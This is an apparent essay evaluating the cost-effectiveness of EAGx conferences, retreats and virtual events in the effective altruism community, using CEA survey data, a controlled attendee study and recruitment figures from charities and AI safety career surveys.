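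At Rotterdam, local student groups did some of the preparation. Irene and Jelle, who run the group at Eindhoven, came with 16 members and wrote up their methods for other organisers. They saw the conference as the high point of a year in which the Dutch community had grown quickly. By then, almost every Dutch university had a group. The conference may have helped these groups, but their earlier growth had other causes.

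The virtual conference was the first EA conference for many attendees. One speaker found the range of countries substantially better than at in-person EA Globals and pointed out that nobody needed a visa.

Small events around a conference can make use of travel that people have already paid for. At Berkeley, volunteers ran a hackathon the day after the conference, where attendees built software and other projects for the movement. At least one attendee named the hackathon as their most valuable experience of the weekend. Nicole (2022), in *Lessons Learned from EA Hackathon following EAGxBerkeley*, suggested that other conferences try the same.

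### Individual outcomes

In July 2022 Ollie Base published three examples of what a conference can lead to, one each from Oxford, Boston and Prague. He said they were some of the best cases CEA had found and did not represent a typical conference experience.

In the Oxford example, an attendee made contacts who helped them plan their training in AI safety. The attendee then applied to and got into two programmes, a fellowship run by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) and ML Safety Scholars, a course on making machine learning systems safe. They put the chance that they would have applied anyway at 10% for the fellowship and 60% for the course.

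By those estimates, the conferences added 0.9 of an application to the fellowship and 0.4 to the course. The attendee had also been to EA Global London, and the estimates cover both events together. They are guesses made afterwards, and a place on a training programme does not guarantee a career in AI safety.

An attendee of the Singapore conference wrote in a later CEA survey that without it they would "never have received funding to do independent alignment research". They said it also gave them the courage to apply to SERI MATS, a program that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors, and that the program accepted them. Another respondent, who had attended either an EAGx or a retreat, met AI safety researchers there who helped them enter the field and explore research agendas. CEA also described a software engineer who left their job to retrain in technical alignment, but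 that person credited EA Global.

In the Prague example, an attendee received and accepted a job offer at the conference, for a role that suited them unexpectedly well.

The Boston example had the largest dollar figure. An attendee reported that their new contacts, whom they probably would not have met otherwise, were worth about $5 million in donations to their employer. Base found this credible because of the person's position. Eli, a member of CEA's EA Global team, had heard from a colleague that the attendee "would probably trade" $5 million in donations for the contacts. The figure is therefore an estimate of the contacts' value and does not mean that anyone donated $5 million.

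The significance of such a trade depends on how badly the employer needed money. Eli guessed that the attendee worked on reducing long-term or existential risks. One commenter pointed out that organisations in that area may be short of skilled people rather than funds, and so would give up more money for a useful contact than a global health charity would. After FTX collapsed, the employer might have preferred to keep the $5 million.

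The commenter also asked how many of the connections people would have made without a conference, for example online. Eli had no data on this but was very confident that it was less than half. If the contacts were worth only a tenth of what the attendee estimated, they would still roughly cover the cost of the Boston conference, so any estimate of its return depends heavily on whether to believe this one attendee.

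## What follow-up surveys and cost comparisons found

In early 2023 Ollie Base, who ran CEA's Community Events Programme, compared the cost-effectiveness of EAGx conferences and small retreats in *Which CEA-funded community-building events are cost-effective?* His best guess was that EAGx produced 1.8 times as much value per dollar as retreats, and he was about 75% confident that EAGx was more cost-effective. A year later, two organisers of an Australian EAGx compared attendees with people who had not attended, and found no lasting change in what attendees did or believed.

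### How Base scored the events

About 500 people answered Base's survey in February and March 2023, three to eight months after their event. Around 450 of them had been to an EAGx and only 50 or so to one of the seven retreats. Most of the retreats brought together people who run local or professional groups.

Base compared the events on three measures. One was connections, for which he averaged the number people gave at the end of the event and the number they gave months later. Another was "impactful" connections, meaning contacts who might help the attendee do more good, for example by leading to a job. He called the last measure "impact points", and awarded them himself after reading what people wrote about the results of the event:

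| Points | Reported outcome |
|---|---|
| 50 | started a project in an EA cause area |
| 20 | got a job, internship or full-time grant at an EA-aligned organisation |
| 10 | switched focus to an EA cause area |
| 5 | met someone they intend to work with on an EA project |
| 1 | met someone who made them take a cause or opportunity more seriously |

The scale is steep because Base expected a few people to account for much of an event's value. The top three stories at each event made up 20–55% of its points, though this is partly a result of the steep scale.

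Base then made two deductions for what would have happened anyway. Attendees estimated how likely the outcome would have been without the event, and organisers said whether they would have found other funding without CEA. From the organisers' answers, he estimated that 16% of the value of EAGx and 35% of the value of the retreats did not depend on CEA.

Suppose someone gets an internship and thinks there was a 25% chance of getting it anyway. If they found it through an EAGx, CEA's credit is:

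20 points × 0.75 × 0.84 = 12.6 points

The same internship found through a retreat earns 20 × 0.75 × 0.65 = 9.75 points. That deduction makes sense for CEA, which wanted to know what its own money achieved. But as Base warned, it is a poor guide for other funders, since retreats lose points partly because someone other than CEA might have funded them. His best guess would have fallen from 1.8 to 1.5 if both kinds of event had been equally likely to go ahead without CEA.

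### Conferences against retreats

| | EAGx | Retreats | Retreat cost ÷ EAGx cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees | 3,568 | 129 | – |
| Direct cost | $2.6 million | $190,000 | – |
| Full cost, with staff and organiser time | $3.14 million | $203,000 | – |
| Full cost per attendee | $880 | $1,573 | 1.8 |
| Full cost per connection | $152 | $310 | 2.0 |
| Full cost per impactful connection | $378 | $797 | 2.1 |
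| Full cost per impact point | $1,219 | $1,711 | 1.4 |

Base weighted connections at 40%, impactful connections at 20% and impact points at 40%, which produces the overall figure of 1.8. He thought anything from 0.7 to 3 was plausible, and saw at least a 10% chance that retreats were more cost-effective.

Nearly all of the advantage comes from cost. EAGx attendees reported an average of 7.1 connections, and retreat attendees reported 6.8. Retreats scored higher on impact points, with about 0.92 per person after the deductions, compared with 0.72 for EAGx. Base had expected retreats to produce deeper and more useful relationships, but he saw the survey as a reason to doubt this. The impact points support his expectation more than the connection counts do.

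The cost-per-point figures are also the least reliable of the three measures. When a commenter asked how much the steep scale mattered, Ollie Base reduced every score above 5 to 5. The cost per point became $1,639 for EAGx and $1,724 for retreats, a difference he said was probably not significant. The change affected 18 answers, all from EAGx attendees. But EAGx supplied 90% of the answers, so there was about a 15% chance that all 18 would come from EAGx even if retreats produced big successes just as often. If two of the 50 or so retreat respondents had reported getting a job and given the retreat full credit, retreats would have come out ahead on this measure.

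### The virtual conference in the totals

Base's count of 3,568 attendees probably includes the roughly 900 at EAGxVirtual, although he lists only the five in-person conferences. He reports that in-person attendees averaged 7.8 connections, 3.3 impactful connections and 1.1 impact points, while virtual attendees averaged 3.7, 1.5 and 0.4. As a check, the table shows these averages multiplied by attendance, minus the 16% that did not depend on CEA.

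| Measure | Expected if all 3,568 came in person | Expected if 900 of them were online | Base's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | 23,400 | 20,300 | 20,667 |
| Impactful connections | 9,900 | 8,500 | 8,300 |
| Impact points | 3,300 | 2,800 | 2,573 |

On all three measures his total is closer to the version with Virtual. This matters because Virtual cost only $50 to $80 per person and pulled the average down. Without it, the full cost of an in-person place was about:

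($3,140,000 − 900 × $80) ÷ 2,668 = $1,150

That is 30% more than the published $880. Retreats still cost more per person, but only about 1.4 times as much. In-person attendees also made more connections than the combined average, which offsets part of the higher cost. Excluding Virtual's costs and results from all three measures lowers Base's best guess from 1.8 to about 1.6. Also removing the deduction for other funders would lower it to roughly 1.3.

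The corrected figure is also high by CEA's later standards. In August 2023, CEA put the direct cost of an in-person EAGx at $300 to $900 per person, before staff salaries and other overheads (CEA 2023). Excluding Virtual, direct costs at the late-2022 conferences averaged about $950 per person, so at least one conference must have cost more than $900 per person. Boston was well within the range, at roughly $520 to $540. The range may describe 2023 prices better, since CEA had begun cutting costs by then.

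### Why CEA did not move everything online

EAGxVirtual had the lowest cost per unit of value. It cost $80 per person and about $22 per connection, compared with $147 per connection at the in-person conferences, without subtracting connections that would have happened anyway. Virtual attendees got roughly half as much value from the event, but it cost less than a tenth as much to run.

One commenter thought this could be the most important finding of the evaluation and was sorry to see it in an appendix. Virtual events also suit parents, people with busy jobs and anyone who lives far from the movement's main cities. Base said the result made him keener on virtual events, but that he did not plan to switch to them entirely.

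When people asked the same question about EA Global, Eli Nathan of CEA wrote that if CEA only wanted connections per dollar, "virtual conferences might be all that we do". He wanted attendees to change their plans, and his impression was that people are much less likely to leave a PhD, for example, after a weekend of video calls. He had no measure of career changes per dollar to support this. Base's impact points give his view some support, since virtual attendees scored 36% of the in-person average on these, compared with 47% on connections. That gap is far too small to offset the difference in cost.

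Counting attendees' time narrows the difference further. If an in-person conference takes 20 hours, a virtual one takes 10, and an hour is worth $50, each connection costs about $276 in person and $157 online. In-person connections still cost more, but less than twice as much instead of nearly seven times as much.

The executive director of one EA organisation had the more basic objection that a very cheap event can have an excellent cost-effectiveness ratio and still achieve very little. Their organisation had once held an online conference for 75 people for $200. No in-person event could match that ratio, yet they knew hardly anyone who thought the format was any good. CEA kept its virtual conference in addition to its in-person ones, and the next one, in November 2023, drew more than 1,300 people, according to that year's *Progress Open Thread*.

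### Whether the retreats were too expensive to be a fair test

Several readers were startled that a retreat could cost $1,573 per person. An organiser from EA Netherlands had run four retreats, where attendees made 4.6 connections on average. The most expensive of the first three cost €260 per person, excluding staff time, or about €57 per connection at that average. Even if staff time doubled the cost, these retreats would have cost less per connection than the in-person EAGx conferences of late 2022.

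Base agreed that the retreats in his sample were fairly expensive. They were longer than the Dutch ones, some paid for travel, and some budgets included the organiser's salary. He pointed out that EAGx had also been expensive that year and was likely to get cheaper. He accepted that "keep retreats cheap" was another reasonable lesson.

EAGx did get cheaper. Fodor and Sarre's *Report and Data for EAGxAustralia 2023* gives a cost of $63 per connection. This is about half the cost of an in-person connection in late 2022, which was about $120 in direct costs, with no deduction for what would have happened without CEA. The report instead compares the $63 with a 2022 figure of $152, which overstates the improvement because the $152 includes staff time and makes that deduction. The lower cost also puts EAGx close to the cheap Dutch retreats. Base therefore had good grounds for preferring EAGx to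 the retreats CEA was actually funding, but much weaker grounds for thinking that large events are cheaper in general.

Other readers objected to the measure itself. One, who had been to about five EA conferences, said that after six months they would ask almost nobody they had met there for a favour, but that they still counted nearly everyone from a retreat ten years earlier as a friend. The executive director also found retreats far more valuable, because they already knew plenty of people and wanted to know them better. Ollie Base replied that this could well be true for people who are already deeply involved, but the difference seemed small for newcomers, who are the main audience for these events.

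### What attendees said they gained

The same survey asked people how the event had been valuable to them. Base sorted the written answers into categories and found that learning came up more often than connections, even though one of the questions asked specifically about connections, which should have raised their count. Learning included finding out about careers or causes and getting something from a particular session.

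Ollie Base concluded that learning was probably a larger source of value than meeting people, but he did not think organisers should put it first, because people can learn about careers and causes from websites and podcasts but have few other chances to meet each other. This is sensible, but it may undervalue the learning, since attendees still learned new things at the conferences even though those websites already existed. How often people mention a benefit is also a weak measure of how much it was worth to them.

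### Attendees compared with people who stayed away

All of these figures depend on people judging what an event did for them, and people who enjoyed a conference may give it too much credit. James Fodor and Miles Tidmarsh (2024), who helped organise EAGxAustralia 2023, tried to avoid the problem by never asking about the conference. They asked attendees about their behaviour and views shortly before it and again about six months later. They put the same questions to a comparison group, mostly people on the conference mailing list who had not attended. The effect of the conference is then:

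effect = change among attendees − change among non-attendees

The surveys had 20 numerical measures, including EA events attended, donations, the priority respondents gave to different causes, and when they had last applied for a job at an EA organisation. Thirty-eight attendees and 40 non-attendees completed both rounds.

Only donations showed a significant difference. Attendees gave A$43 more than before and non-attendees gave A$1,263 less, an apparent effect of A$1,306. Fodor and Tidmarsh did not believe this effect was real, because many Australians donate once a year, just before the tax year ends in June. Those gifts fell within the six months covered by the first survey but not the six months covered by the second. Both groups barely changed on everything else, and for most measures Fodor and Tidmarsh could rule out an effect larger than about 20%.

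Base welcomed the study on behalf of CEA's events team but did not expect it to change the team's strategy. He thought the sample was too small. He also said that EAGx mainly aims for concrete changes, such as a new job or collaborator, and that much of the value probably comes from a few people.

The study may have been too small to detect modest average changes or rare successes. A survey researcher estimated that it had only a 22.8% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 points on its answer scales, the equivalent of a fifth of attendees moving up one point. Detecting that shift reliably would take about 200 people in each group. Rare successes are even harder to detect. About 4% of the EAGx attendees in Base's survey reported something he scored above 5, and at that rate a group of 38 would include one or two such people.

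Sample size is a weaker explanation for the result on connections. Respondents reported how many people in the movement they knew well enough to ask for a favour, which is almost exactly CEA's definition of a connection. Attendees started with an average of 12.9. The conference's own survey recorded 7.31 new connections per person, so the average should have risen to about 20 if these had lasted, but the study found no significant rise. It had easily detected a gap of eight between the two groups at the start, so it should have had a good chance of detecting a gain of seven.

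Some of the new connections probably lapsed within six months, or regular attendees were replacing old contacts that had faded. People may also count more generously just after a conference. Base found that attendees reported about the same number of new connections when he asked again months later, but someone can remember making seven contacts without still being in touch with all of them.

A commenter also objected that many people who go to an EAGx are regulars whose involvement is steady from year to year, and that the conference could be what keeps it steady. Tidmarsh answered that a boost which wears off and needs renewing should still show up as more activity in the six months after a conference than in the six months before. That answer holds for effects that fade quickly, but not for ones that last for years. The survey would also miss a committed person's move to more useful work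 if they kept going to the same number of events.

The study is reasonable evidence about 2022 conferences with a similar crowd. EAGxAustralia 2023 had 279 attendees, and its connections per person were close to the in-person average for late 2022. The study is weaker evidence about Boston, where the organisers aimed for a majority of newcomers. It did not separate first-timers from regulars, and a first conference probably changes people more than a third or fourth, as several commenters said of their own experience.

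Fodor and Tidmarsh suggested a better test for a larger conference, which was to randomly admit half of about 60 borderline applicants and follow up both halves. This would deal with the differences between attendees and non-attendees. The test would still be too small to detect rare successes, and it would only measure the effect on borderline applicants.

### Recruitment to charities and AI safety

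An organisation that recruits at conferences can check whether its applicants attended them, which avoids some of the problems with asking attendees. Charity Entrepreneurship did this for one round of its programme and shared the results in CEA's *Getting organizational value from EA conferences, featuring Charity Entrepreneurship’s experience*. Of 720 applicants, 325 had been to an EA Global or EAGx where the charity was present, and 169 had spoken to its staff or joined one of its sessions there.

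It also counted applications by event. The six EAGx conferences it listed brought in 218, and the two EA Globals 91. EAGxBerlin produced the most, with 71, or about one for every 13 attendees. EA Global London produced 47, about one for every 30. EAGxBoston produced 21 from around 900 attendees, while EAGxSingapore produced 24, although its organisers had planned for little more than 200 people. For this employer at least, some of the new regional conferences were better for recruiting than CEA's flagship events.

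However, an application is only an early step towards a new charity, and some of these people would have applied without a conference. Charity Entrepreneurship also reported that half of its founders had been in contact with its outreach at conferences, compared with 23% of this round's applicants who had dealt with it directly there. That suggests conferences supplied stronger candidates as well as more of them. But the founders probably came from several rounds, and contact with outreach may include more limited contact than a conversation or a workshop. Including those who had only attended a conference where the organisation was present, the applicants' figure rises to 45%, close to the founders' 50%.

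*EA Survey 2022* found that a growing share of the movement's members named EAGx as important in getting them involved. It also found that 13% listed an EAGx among the biggest influences on their ability to do good in the past year, up from 6% in 2020, when the question was not limited to the past year. Much of that rise may simply reflect that more people had attended one.

The evidence on AI safety is less specific. Asya's *The case for AI safety capacity building work* describes a 2023 Open Philanthropy survey of 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. The survey asked them to name the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them a list to choose from. EA Global and EAGx together came up in 12% of answers, compared with 25% for university groups and 20% for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

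This is a respectable share for events that last a weekend. But the survey covered only people who had entered the field or looked promising, so it cannot show how many attendees enter the field because of a conference. Asya also published summaries of eight careers, mostly in AI safety. Five of the eight people had been to a retreat or a specialist workshop, and none of the summaries mentions an EAGx. The eight were hand-picked, but their careers fit the view that small events matter more for people already close to the work.
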